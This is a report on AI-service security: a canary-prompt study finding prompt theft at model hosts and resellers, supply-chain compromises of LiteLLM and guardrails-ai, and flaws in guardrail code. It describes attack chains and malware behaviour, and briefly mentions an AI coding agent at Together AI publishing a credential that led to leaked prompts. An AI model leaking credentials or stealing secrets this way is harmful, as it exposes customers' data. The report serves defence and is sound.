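Customers normally can't check what happens to a prompt after they send it, but Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found a way to test this. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and waited to see whether anyone used what was in them. HD Moore (2026), the company's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing computer security, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

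Each prompt carried unique canary credentials and web links, so Dragos could trace any use of them to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026). Many of the credentials were keys to empty AWS accounts in which Amazon logged every action.

The researchers also mapped the routes requests took. In each request, they included a link to an image on their own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. They sent slightly malformed requests too, because each router wraps the error message it receives from the next one, and the nested messages reveal the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

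#### Thefts at three model hosts

Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from at least three model hosts, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach went back to mid-July. The hosts were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied along with the planted secrets.

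The largest theft happened in late October. During a few short windows, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one host, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent exactly once. The attacker made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, testing some keys within hours, searching the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and trying to add new users to keep access if someone cancelled the key. According to The Hacker News, one attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts at once, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server.

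Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. From this, Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though the host hasn't confirmed this. If Dragos is right, the copying happened before the system decided what to store, and no retention setting could have prevented it.

At the other two hosts, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

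The count of three breached hosts is a minimum, because Dragos would have seen no trace of a thief who copied the prompts but never tried the keys or opened the links.

#### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

The thefts at the three hosts involved break-ins, but other people obtained the prompts by selling cheap access to models. One marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers undercut the others, logged the requests and read them. They seem to have been individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them, then tested several of the AWS keys from the same computer.

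A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. One of the AWS keys had gone through a different router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling anyone. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, similar to the unexplained extra tokens that Wu and colleagues found on their relays' bills.

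#### Prompts that flowed back to an AI lab

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the secret links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models between July and October. That included about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The lab also fetched links from prompts that the researchers sent through US companies that resell access to its models.

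An automatic fetch doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt, because a security scanner might open a link to check for malware and then discard it. But twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

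Like the lab, one large US provider revisited a link it had been sent. It was still fetching the secret link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service.

### What OpenRouter and the hosts did next

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. Dragos had flagged some of those providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified all customers who might have been affected.

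OpenRouter also stated that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. That statement is based on the test results, which are weaker evidence than an investigation of OpenRouter's own systems, though nothing in the published results contradicts it. The company is adapting the canary method to test providers continually and is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. An endpoint that lost its status has to pass validation to get it back.

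Dragos hasn't named the three breached hosts and OpenRouter hasn't named the three providers it removed, so they may not be the same three. But several companies have come forward, and Patrick Cornelißen (2026) collected the first admissions in *Dragos*.

Together AI, a large US model host, leaked customers' prompts that it had deliberately saved. Its *Security event* (2026) concerns requests from June and July. According to Hamza Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and put them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code. Someone found it, downloaded the samples and searched them for passwords and keys. Five of the credentials that the intruder tested were Dragos canaries. Together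 AI says it had authorisation to collect the samples. That may well be true, but it wouldn't have reassured customers who assumed that their prompts weren't being collected.

At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without all of its security measures. From 21 October to 8 November, the attacker could read requests as the server processed them. This period overlaps with the large theft that Dragos saw, but neither company has publicly connected the two incidents. At Novita, a routing fault sent MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes the MiniMax models, more of the requests for those models than customers expected.

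MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax has deleted the saved links and turned off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

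| Company | How the text got out | Could a promise not to store it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded saved samples | Yes, if it had covered the samples |
| Phala | An attacker could read requests during processing | No |
| NEAR AI | An intruder could watch requests during processing | No |
| Novita | A fault sent requests to another company | Only if the other company also kept the promise |
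| MiniMax | A security tool saved and opened links | The promise existed, and the tool saved links anyway |

All of these companies host or make models, and none of the incidents involved a guardrail vendor. The reseller findings don't apply well to guardrail vendors, which don't auction their customers' requests to the cheapest bidder. The thefts are more relevant, because a hosted guardrail also has a point where incoming text becomes readable, and an intruder there could copy it regardless of the retention policy. MiniMax's case may be the closest, because a guardrail might also reasonably open links to check whether they are dangerous.

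Dragos advises developers to plant fake "canary" credentials in what they send to AI services and to treat any use of one as an incident. Guardrail customers can do the same, but they should plant a unique web link as well as a key. A vendor such as NeuralTrust removes credentials before it stores the text, so a thief who copied the stored version would not see the key.

### Two breaches that reached security companies

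Two incidents in 2025 affected companies that sell guardrails, even though customers could reasonably expect a security company to protect their data better than a young model host does. None of the affected companies reported losing guardrail data.

F5 disclosed on 15 October 2025 that attackers working for a foreign government had had long-term access to some of its systems. They had downloaded details of unannounced security flaws and part of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main line of traffic-management products. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software.

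None of the stolen material that F5 described came from a guardrail. F5 discovered spies in its network on 9 August, before it owned a guardrail product, and completed its purchase of CalypsoAI on 29 September. The US Justice Department had allowed F5 to delay disclosing the intrusion, so for 16 days after the purchase, CalypsoAI's customers had to trust F5 with no way of knowing that it had recently been breached.

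The other incident began at Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Its website chatbot, Drift, connects to the databases where companies keep their customer records, many of them run by Salesforce. Drift connects using OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository in the spring of 2025, moved on to Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used them to copy records from Salesforce databases. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

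Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell guardrails, were among the victims. Palo Alto Networks lost mostly business contacts, sales records and basic information about support cases. Cloudflare lost the text of support cases. It found 104 of its own access tokens in that text and replaced them all. Neither company reported that the attackers had reached its products or any prompts that passed through them.

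Leaked support cases can still expose prompts, because a customer reporting a false alarm may well paste the blocked message into the ticket. The message then sits in a sales database, outside any retention policy that covers the guardrail, and a third company's chatbot may have credentials for that database.

### Five hundred firms and one vendor

The Drift theft is an example of concentration, because attackers reached hundreds of companies by breaking into one. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows what concentration does and doesn't change.

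Suppose 500 firms each keep their prompts on their own systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. The expected number of firms exposed per year is 500 × 0.02 = 10. If all 500 instead keep their prompts with one vendor that also has a 2% chance of a breach, and a breach there would expose every firm, the expected number is still 0.02 × 500 = 10.

The yearly pattern is very different, though. With separate stores, between 5 and 15 firms are hit in about nine years out of ten, and a year with no firms hit is expected about once in 24,000 years. With the shared vendor, all 500 firms are hit in one year out of 50, and none are hit in the other 49.

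Each firm's risk is 2% in both cases, but 500 simultaneous breaches are harder to deal with than 500 scattered ones. The same few specialist firms investigate most large breaches, and they can't take 500 new clients in a week. If the 500 firms are all hospitals, their patients can't avoid the problem by going to a different hospital. However, a thief with 500 companies' secrets may take a while to use those of any one company.

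The calculation also understates the risk of using a vendor, because it assumes that firms no longer hold their own copies, when they usually do. A hospital that buys a hosted guardrail still runs the chatbot and probably still logs the conversations. If its own systems and the vendor's each have an independent 2% annual chance of a breach, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. Across 500 firms, the expected number affected each year rises from 10 to almost 20.

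The vendor's chance of a breach could be higher than 2%, because a bigger store of prompts is worth more to a thief. If one firm's prompts would bring in $10,000, the vendor's collection might bring in $5 million, enough to justify spending months on the attack or buying a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Governments may also be interested in the collection, even if no single firm's data would have tempted them to attack.

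The vendor also has more to spend on defence. If each of the 500 firms pays it $10,000 a year and it spends a tenth of that on security, it has $500,000 a year to protect one system. Few of those firms would spend nearly that much to guard a log of chatbot conversations. A full-time security team might notice within an hour an intrusion that would take a hospital's overworked IT department a year to notice, if it noticed at all.

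Pooling helps if the vendor's better defence lowers the risk more than extra attention from attackers raises it. If the extra attention triples the vendor's risk from 2% to 6%, the expected number of firms exposed through the vendor is 30. If better defence halves the risk from 2% to 1%, the number is 5. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't settle which effect is larger. F5 had far more money for security than most of its customers, and spies still stayed in its systems for a long time. The three hosts in the Dragos study hadn't noticed their intruders at all. But companies that fend off attacks don't publish incident reports, so a collection of breaches will always make large data stores look bad.

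The risk that one break-in exposes all 500 firms is easier to reduce, because it depends on how the vendor stores the text. If the vendor deletes messages after a day, a thief who copies the database gets only one day's messages from each firm. If each customer holds its own encryption key, as with Velatir, the thief also needs 500 keys to read every firm's messages. Neither measure protects messages that the service is reading during the break-in.

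## Attacks through the vendor's software packages

A customer who runs a guardrail in-house still has to install the vendor's code, and an attacker who tampers with that code before it is installed gets all the access the guardrail has. Attackers did this three times in 2026: once to guardrails-ai, the framework that Harvey later bought, and twice to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that can run guardrails on the traffic it carries.

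Hosted services also have this problem, because vendors build them from open-source packages. A malicious package could end up on the servers that read every customer's prompts.

### How guardrail code reaches a customer

Both projects publish their code as Python packages. A new version normally passes through four stages on its way to a user, and an attacker can add code at any of them.

1. Developers keep the source code in a repository, usually on the website GitHub, where every change leaves a record called a commit. An attacker with a developer's access token can add a commit too. In an open-source project anyone can read the commits, so somebody may notice.
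2. An automated build system takes the source, tests it, scans it for known flaws and packs it into an installable file. GitHub's build system is called GitHub Actions, and the scripts it runs are called workflows. An attacker who controls the build can put code into the package that never appears in the public source.
3. The build system uploads the package to a registry. The main registry for Python is PyPI, which accepts an upload from anyone who holds a valid publishing token for that package. A thief with the token can skip the source and the build, and upload any file under the project's name.
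4. The customer's machine downloads the package, often with a command called pip. Unless the customer has named a version, pip normally picks the newest. It also installs the package's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, so malicious code can arrive in a package the customer has never heard of.

Many projects also publish container images, which go to a separate registry.

The build system usually holds the most secrets. It needs a credential to upload the package, and it often also has passwords for cloud accounts and test databases. Any tool that runs during the build may be able to read these secrets.

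### Why attackers want software that holds many keys

LiteLLM lets an application call more than 100 models through one interface, so it needs a key for every model provider the customer uses. A post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), explains that LiteLLM's server stores those keys in a database, so an intruder on the server gets all of them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who similarly say that the thief doesn't have to break into the model providers.

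Stolen model keys are easy to use, as Liu and colleagues found when they leaked one of their own. Keys to a cloud account can be more useful to an attacker, because they may give access to the databases behind the application.

A guardrail that only answers side calls needs none of these keys, but a library can read all the keys the application has.

Provider keys weren't the original aim of the March attack on LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* concludes that the attackers weren't specifically after AI companies and reached LiteLLM through a tool it happened to use. The October attack clearly did target provider keys. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware copied them out of LiteLLM's database. The attacker had already searched LiteLLM's internal systems, mainly for provider keys.

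### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The March attack began at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build systems, and LiteLLM was one of them.

In late February 2026, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's own build system and stole the access token of an automated account called aqua-bot. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, which took several days. It didn't cancel all the old credentials at the same time. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Aqua accepts that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

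On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used Aqua's credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also tampered with the component that runs Trivy inside a GitHub workflow. Developers choose a version of that component by its tag, a label that points to a commit. Anyone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to a different commit. TeamPCP moved all but one of the tags (75 of 76 in BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), 76 of 77 in Trend Micro's count), so projects set to use an old, trusted version received the new malicious code.

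The poisoned scanner searched the build machine's memory and files for secrets and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the usual scan and printed the usual results, so a developer reading them would have seen nothing wrong.

One of the secrets was a token for publishing LiteLLM. According to PyPI's incident report, cited in the Korean post, the attackers used an API token stolen through Trivy to upload the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded straight to PyPI, and the maintainers found no malicious code in the main branch of their repository.

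Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code ran when somebody started LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra .pth file, a type that Python reads every time it starts. This made the malware run whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

Trend Micro found that the malware looked for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys for model providers. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers. If the machine was part of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together, the malware tried to install itself on all the other machines. It also left a backdoor that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes.

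The malware was discovered because the attackers made a programming mistake. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the .pth file started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, traced one such crash on his computer to LiteLLM and raised the alarm. He hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM, but an extension he was testing for the code editor Cursor had pulled it in as a dependency. Trend Micro thinks that without the attackers' mistake, the malware could have run for days or weeks before anyone noticed.

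#### How long the malicious versions were available

Published accounts disagree on how long the packages were available. NHS Digital (2026), which sends security alerts to English health services, says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. Trend Micro also gives about three hours. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give about 40 minutes and say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC.

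Quarantine blocks new downloads, while deletion removes the files, so LiteLLM's two times are consistent. They don't explain 13:38, which may refer to a later step. The 40-minute figure is probably the best estimate of how long pip would have installed the malware, since LiteLLM's staff dealt with PyPI directly. But a customer checking its machines should use the longer window. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, and a company's own package cache could have kept serving the bad files after PyPI stopped.

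The difference is large because people download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. At that average rate, there are about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. Many of those would have been older versions, so the malware reached fewer machines than either total.

Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service and users of its official container image didn't receive the malware. As a precaution, several projects that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow and CrewAI, changed their requirements the same day to avoid the bad versions. When Trend Micro wrote its account, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used any of the stolen credentials.

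### The malicious release of guardrails-ai

Seven weeks later, at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, itself a guardrail product, on PyPI.

According to the project's security advisory, as relayed in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, an attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. Those workflows exposed the secrets the project used to publish software, and the attacker used them to upload the new version.

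Gurucul, a security company, compared it with version 0.10.0 and found about 15 added lines in a file that Python runs whenever a program imports guardrails-ai. On a Linux machine, the added lines downloaded a second program from an outside address, saved it under the name "transformers.pyz" and ran it. Transformers is also the name of a popular AI library, so the file might not look out of place on a machine that runs guard models. Because the harmful part was on the attacker's server, the attacker could replace it at any time without publishing another version.

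Google's open-source security team attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the team's entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect every package they give access to. The same wave of attacks hit more than 170 packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, and the Python package of the AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that incident. A worm of this kind could also have stolen the guardrails-ai employee's token, but Gurucul's account doesn't establish how the thief got it.

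Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. At the download rate Harvey reported, the package averages about 700 downloads every two hours. The quarantine also blocked the clean versions, so the maintainers temporarily had users install version 0.10.0 directly from GitHub. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a later version, 0.10.2, as safe.

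The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10. The score is high because the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine and can take full control once somebody installs the package. It measures the harm to an affected machine, not how many machines the attack reached.

The maintainers saw no requests to their own infrastructure from version 0.10.1 and found no evidence in their logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This is reassuring for customers of the company's hosted services, but much less so for anyone who installed the package, because the malware fetched its second stage from the attacker's server and could have stolen data from a customer's machine without contacting Guardrails AI. The maintainers told those users to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on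 it. They also cancelled all customers' keys for two of their services, Snowglobe and Guardrails Hub, on 13 May.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March, with the stated aims of limiting what each package could access, cutting the number of secrets in the build and preventing tampering with releases. It began signing its container images, and on 8 September it published an updated auditor's report on its security controls. But on 21 October, in LiteLLM's words, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

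*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) sets out the company's findings. The incident began on 27 May, when a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool was added to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, and it still worked four and a half months later.

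The tool was an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes. It needed a GitHub token to do this, and its token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token, which gave control over every repository. GitHub makes owners confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, but that check doesn't apply to tokens of this type.

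The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect any secrets the build system could access, and obtained two engineers' tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) dates workflows of this kind to 11 days before the release. An alert on unfamiliar workflows might have exposed the attacker more than a week before the release.

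To publish a malicious version, the attacker needed LiteLLM's release system to fetch code from a different repository. The attacker first proposed this as an ordinary change to make it look routine, but couldn't get the approvals LiteLLM's rules required. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

Releases had also needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to ship fixes faster. One engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the device rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous entries in the logs.

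The package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, which was 4:40 am in California. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Some of those images carried general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so customers could receive the malware without asking for version 1.107.0. Enterprise customers, who get LiteLLM from a private registry, weren't affected.

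Like the malware in version 1.82.8, this malware ran whenever Python started. Singh found that it stole browser passwords, cloud keys, and the keys in LiteLLM's database. Every hour, a background program looked up the address of the attacker's server in a file on GitHub, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran new code from that server.

### Why one break-in led to the next

The attackers had valid credentials that allowed far more than their ordinary use required, so none of these attacks needed a flaw in the guardrail or gateway code. The employee's token at Guardrails AI could start workflows in several repositories, and an experimental agent tool at LiteLLM had credentials for the entire organisation.

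An attacker with one stolen credential can use build systems to steal many more. A scanner such as Trivy has to read files, settings and sometimes memory to check them, and the publishing token is often in one of those places. TeamPCP used what it stole through Trivy to attack KICS, another security scanner, on 23 March and LiteLLM a day later. A team that adds a scanner to make its releases safer also gives the scanner's maintainers, and anyone who breaks into their accounts, a way to read the team's secrets.

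Customers install guardrails for safety and let them read everything, as they do with scanners. A poisoned guardrail could keep returning correct verdicts while copying the application's secrets, just as the poisoned Trivy kept printing correct scan results.

Aqua and LiteLLM each knew about an exposure before the attack, but neither closed it completely. Aqua left some old credentials working while it issued new ones, and LiteLLM missed one key on its list. Replacing credentials is tedious, and missing even one can leave an attacker with all the access they need.

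These attacks are more direct evidence about guardrails than the router studies are, because guardrails-ai is a guardrail and LiteLLM can run guardrails. But all three attacks hit open-source packages, and outsiders found the first two within hours. Commercial vendors use build systems too, but if a vendor keeps its source secret, malware in its container might stay hidden longer, because outsiders can't compare a suspicious release with the source and fewer people will have the package installed.

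### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | guardrails-ai, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Yes, unless the customer upgraded that day | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
| Waiting a week before installing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Signed build records | Yes, if customers checked them | Perhaps | Probably not |
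| Separate keys with few permissions | Less to steal | Less to steal, and perhaps no way to publish | Would have broken the chain inside LiteLLM |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Would have blocked the theft | Would have blocked the second stage | Would have blocked the theft |

#### Pinned versions

Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install. The customer can also add a hash of the file, and the installer then refuses any file that doesn't match. A customer who had pinned a clean version would have kept it through all three attacks. LiteLLM's own container image stayed clean in March because its dependency list named exact versions.

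The list has to include the dependencies of dependencies, or a customer could receive LiteLLM the way McMahon did. The customer should pin container images and GitHub components by hash rather than by tag, because a tag can be changed to point to different code. TeamPCP's rewritten tags would not have affected a project that had pinned the exact commit.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one someone recorded earlier. Anyone who updated their list during those 40 minutes in March could have recorded the hash of the malware. Pinning also holds back security fixes until someone updates the list, so a customer who pins a guardrail and never updates it will eventually run a version with known flaws.

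#### A waiting period

PyPI blocked each malicious version within hours, so a customer who waited a week before installing any new version would have avoided them all. The same precaution might have protected LiteLLM from the March attack. TeamPCP published the poisoned Trivy release on 19 March and attacked LiteLLM five days later, so a one-week wait would have kept that release out of LiteLLM's build. The wait might not have kept out the rewritten tags, which delivered new code under old version numbers.

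Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In March, a mistake by the attackers exposed it. Better-written malware could go undetected for two weeks. A customer also needs a way to skip the wait for urgent security fixes, and an attacker could try to disguise a malicious release as one.

#### Short-lived publishing credentials

An ordinary PyPI token works until somebody cancels it, so a thief can use it days later from anywhere. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, which checks that a request comes from the project's registered workflow and then issues a token that expires within minutes. Trusted Publishing would have stopped the March attack, because the thieves uploaded from outside LiteLLM's build system.

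The case of guardrails-ai is less clear. The project had no permanent publishing token to steal, so the attacker could not have uploaded the package directly. But someone who could start the project's workflows might have been able to start an official release. The October attacker did that at LiteLLM, and PyPI accepted the package because it came from the right workflow.

#### Signed build records

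A build record signed by the build system states which source code and workflow produced a package. The files that the attackers uploaded by hand in March would have had no valid record, so a customer who required one would have rejected them. The same applies to guardrails-ai if its attacker also bypassed the official build. But few people would have benefited unless their installer checked the record automatically.

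In October the official pipeline built and signed the image, so the signature was genuine. LiteLLM has since replaced its image-signing key, and in November it switched to a method with no stored key. This prevents attackers from stealing the key and signing images elsewhere, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign any image.

Comparing the package with its source would have worked better. Singh found that no public commit contained the malicious folder or the line that added it to the package. The release also didn't match its own tag, since the source at tag 1.107.0 gave its version number as 1.108.0. A customer could automate this comparison for open-source packages, although harmless differences would raise some false alarms. For example, LiteLLM's legitimate releases contain a few small edits that aren't in the public source.

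#### Separate keys with few permissions

Separate keys limit what malware can steal, though they don't keep it out. If a hospital gives its chatbot, its billing software and its test systems separate keys, each with its own spending limit, malware on a test machine gets only the test key. The hospital can also cancel that key without stopping the chatbot. Storing provider keys together in a gateway database removes much of this advantage, because one theft takes them all.

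The same practice would have helped most inside LiteLLM. If the agent platform had held a token that could only propose changes to one repository, the forgotten master key would have given the attacker access to an experimental tool but not to the release system. Customers can't see how a vendor's tokens are set up, but they can ask which accounts and automated tools can publish a release, and whether any can do so alone.

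#### Limits on outgoing connections

All three pieces of malware contacted addresses that no guardrail needs. A customer's firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have stopped the March and October malware from sending off what they had collected. In the guardrails-ai case, it would have blocked the download of the harmful second program.

The list of approved addresses has to be exact. TeamPCP chose "models.litellm.cloud" to look like normal LiteLLM traffic, and its backdoor used "checkmarx.zone", which resembles the name of a real security company. A rule that allowed any address containing "litellm" would have let the stolen secrets out. Approved sites can also carry malicious traffic. The October backdoor looked up its server's address on GitHub, which many companies have to allow. Malware with a stolen GitHub token could also upload secrets there.

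Only a container that answers side calls can run with no internet access, because a gateway has to reach the model providers and a library shares the application's connections.

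## Bugs and outages in the guardrail itself

A guardrail can fail even if nobody has tampered with its code. Bugs are more dangerous in a guardrail than in most business software because outsiders can choose its input. Unlike a payroll program, which mostly processes figures from the company's own staff, a guardrail has to process messages that may come from attackers, along with any web pages and documents an agent has fetched.

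Ordinary programming mistakes in a guardrail can give an attacker a way in. The parser that reads incoming text or files may run part of that input as code. The database behind a gateway may answer unauthorized requests. Even if the code is correct, the guard model can still misjudge a message.

### Older security products with the same problem

Antivirus programs have been in this position for decades, because they have to open suspicious files to check them. Some also decrypt web traffic by installing their own certificate on the computer, as some guardrail programs for employees' devices do. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* describes a 2015 test of three popular antivirus suites by the journalist Hanno Böck. All three made their users' connections less secure, by exposing them to known attacks or supporting weaker encryption.

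*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) measured the problem on a much larger scale. When a browser opens a TLS connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and each browser's list is distinctive. A product that intercepts the connection opens its own connection to the website and sends a different list. The website then receives a request that appears to come from Firefox, for example, but with a list Firefox would never send. The researchers looked for such mismatches in 7.75 billion connections and graded the security of the intercepted ones.

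| Where they measured | Share of connections intercepted | Share of those made less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare's network, US only | 10.9% | 54% |

They also tested the products in early 2016. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate interception products exposed connections to known attacks, and five had severe flaws, such as failing to check websites' certificates properly. Of 20 antivirus and similar programs for personal computers, 18 reduced security. Some manufacturers had written or modified the encryption code themselves and made mistakes, while others shipped code that was years out of date. Check Point's product, one of the 12 corporate ones, accepted expired certificates. That result is ten years old and concerns a different product, so it isn't evidence about Check Point's guardrail, but it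 shows that an established security company can make such mistakes.

Users had little chance of noticing, because their browsers could check only the connection to the interception product. Similarly, an application that uses an inline gateway can check only its connection to the gateway. If the gateway didn't check the model provider's certificate, an attacker on the network between them could impersonate the provider and read everything the gateway sends, unnoticed. A side call avoids this risk because the application still connects directly to the model provider.

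### Flaws in guardrail and gateway code

HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) describes a flaw (CVE-2024-45858) in guardrails-ai, the framework that attackers later poisoned. Customers could write their guardrail's rules in an XML file, and the framework ran some of the text in that file as Python code. An attacker could post a useful-looking rule file on a forum and then run any command on the computer of anyone who loaded it.

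The victim had to load the file to trigger this flaw, so a chatbot user couldn't trigger it by sending a message. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2024. The maintainers released a fix on 17 September, and HiddenLayer published the details the next day. GCVE (2024), a database of software flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from the day of publication. The assessment lists a demonstration of the flaw but no attacks, and HiddenLayer doesn't report any either.

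#### LiteLLM's key check

Attackers moved much faster on a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208. Every request to a LiteLLM gateway carries a key, which the gateway looks up in its database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the gateway pasted whatever the caller sent into the text of the database query. A caller could send database commands in place of a key, and the database would run them. This is called SQL injection, and programmers have known how to prevent it for decades. The gateway ran the query before deciding whether to admit the caller, so an attacker needed no account.

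A flaw in LiteLLM let an attacker read and possibly change the database that held the customer's keys for model providers. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and released a fixed version before publishing an advisory.

Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig reports in *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which many automated warning systems follow. LiteLLM had posted the advisory on its own page four days earlier, so an attacker watching that page could have known about the flaw more than five days before that attempt. Clark told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours. The LiteLLM case fits that claim only if the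 time is counted from the GitHub database listing.

The attacker knew what to look for. They first targeted the three tables that held LiteLLM's own access keys, the keys for model providers and the server's settings, and ignored the tables of users and teams. When one table name failed, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's unusual capitalization. Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a working key. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it.

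Version 1.82.6, the last release before the malicious ones in March, had this flaw, so a customer who pinned that version to avoid the malware was vulnerable to this attack.

#### LiteLLM's guardrail tester

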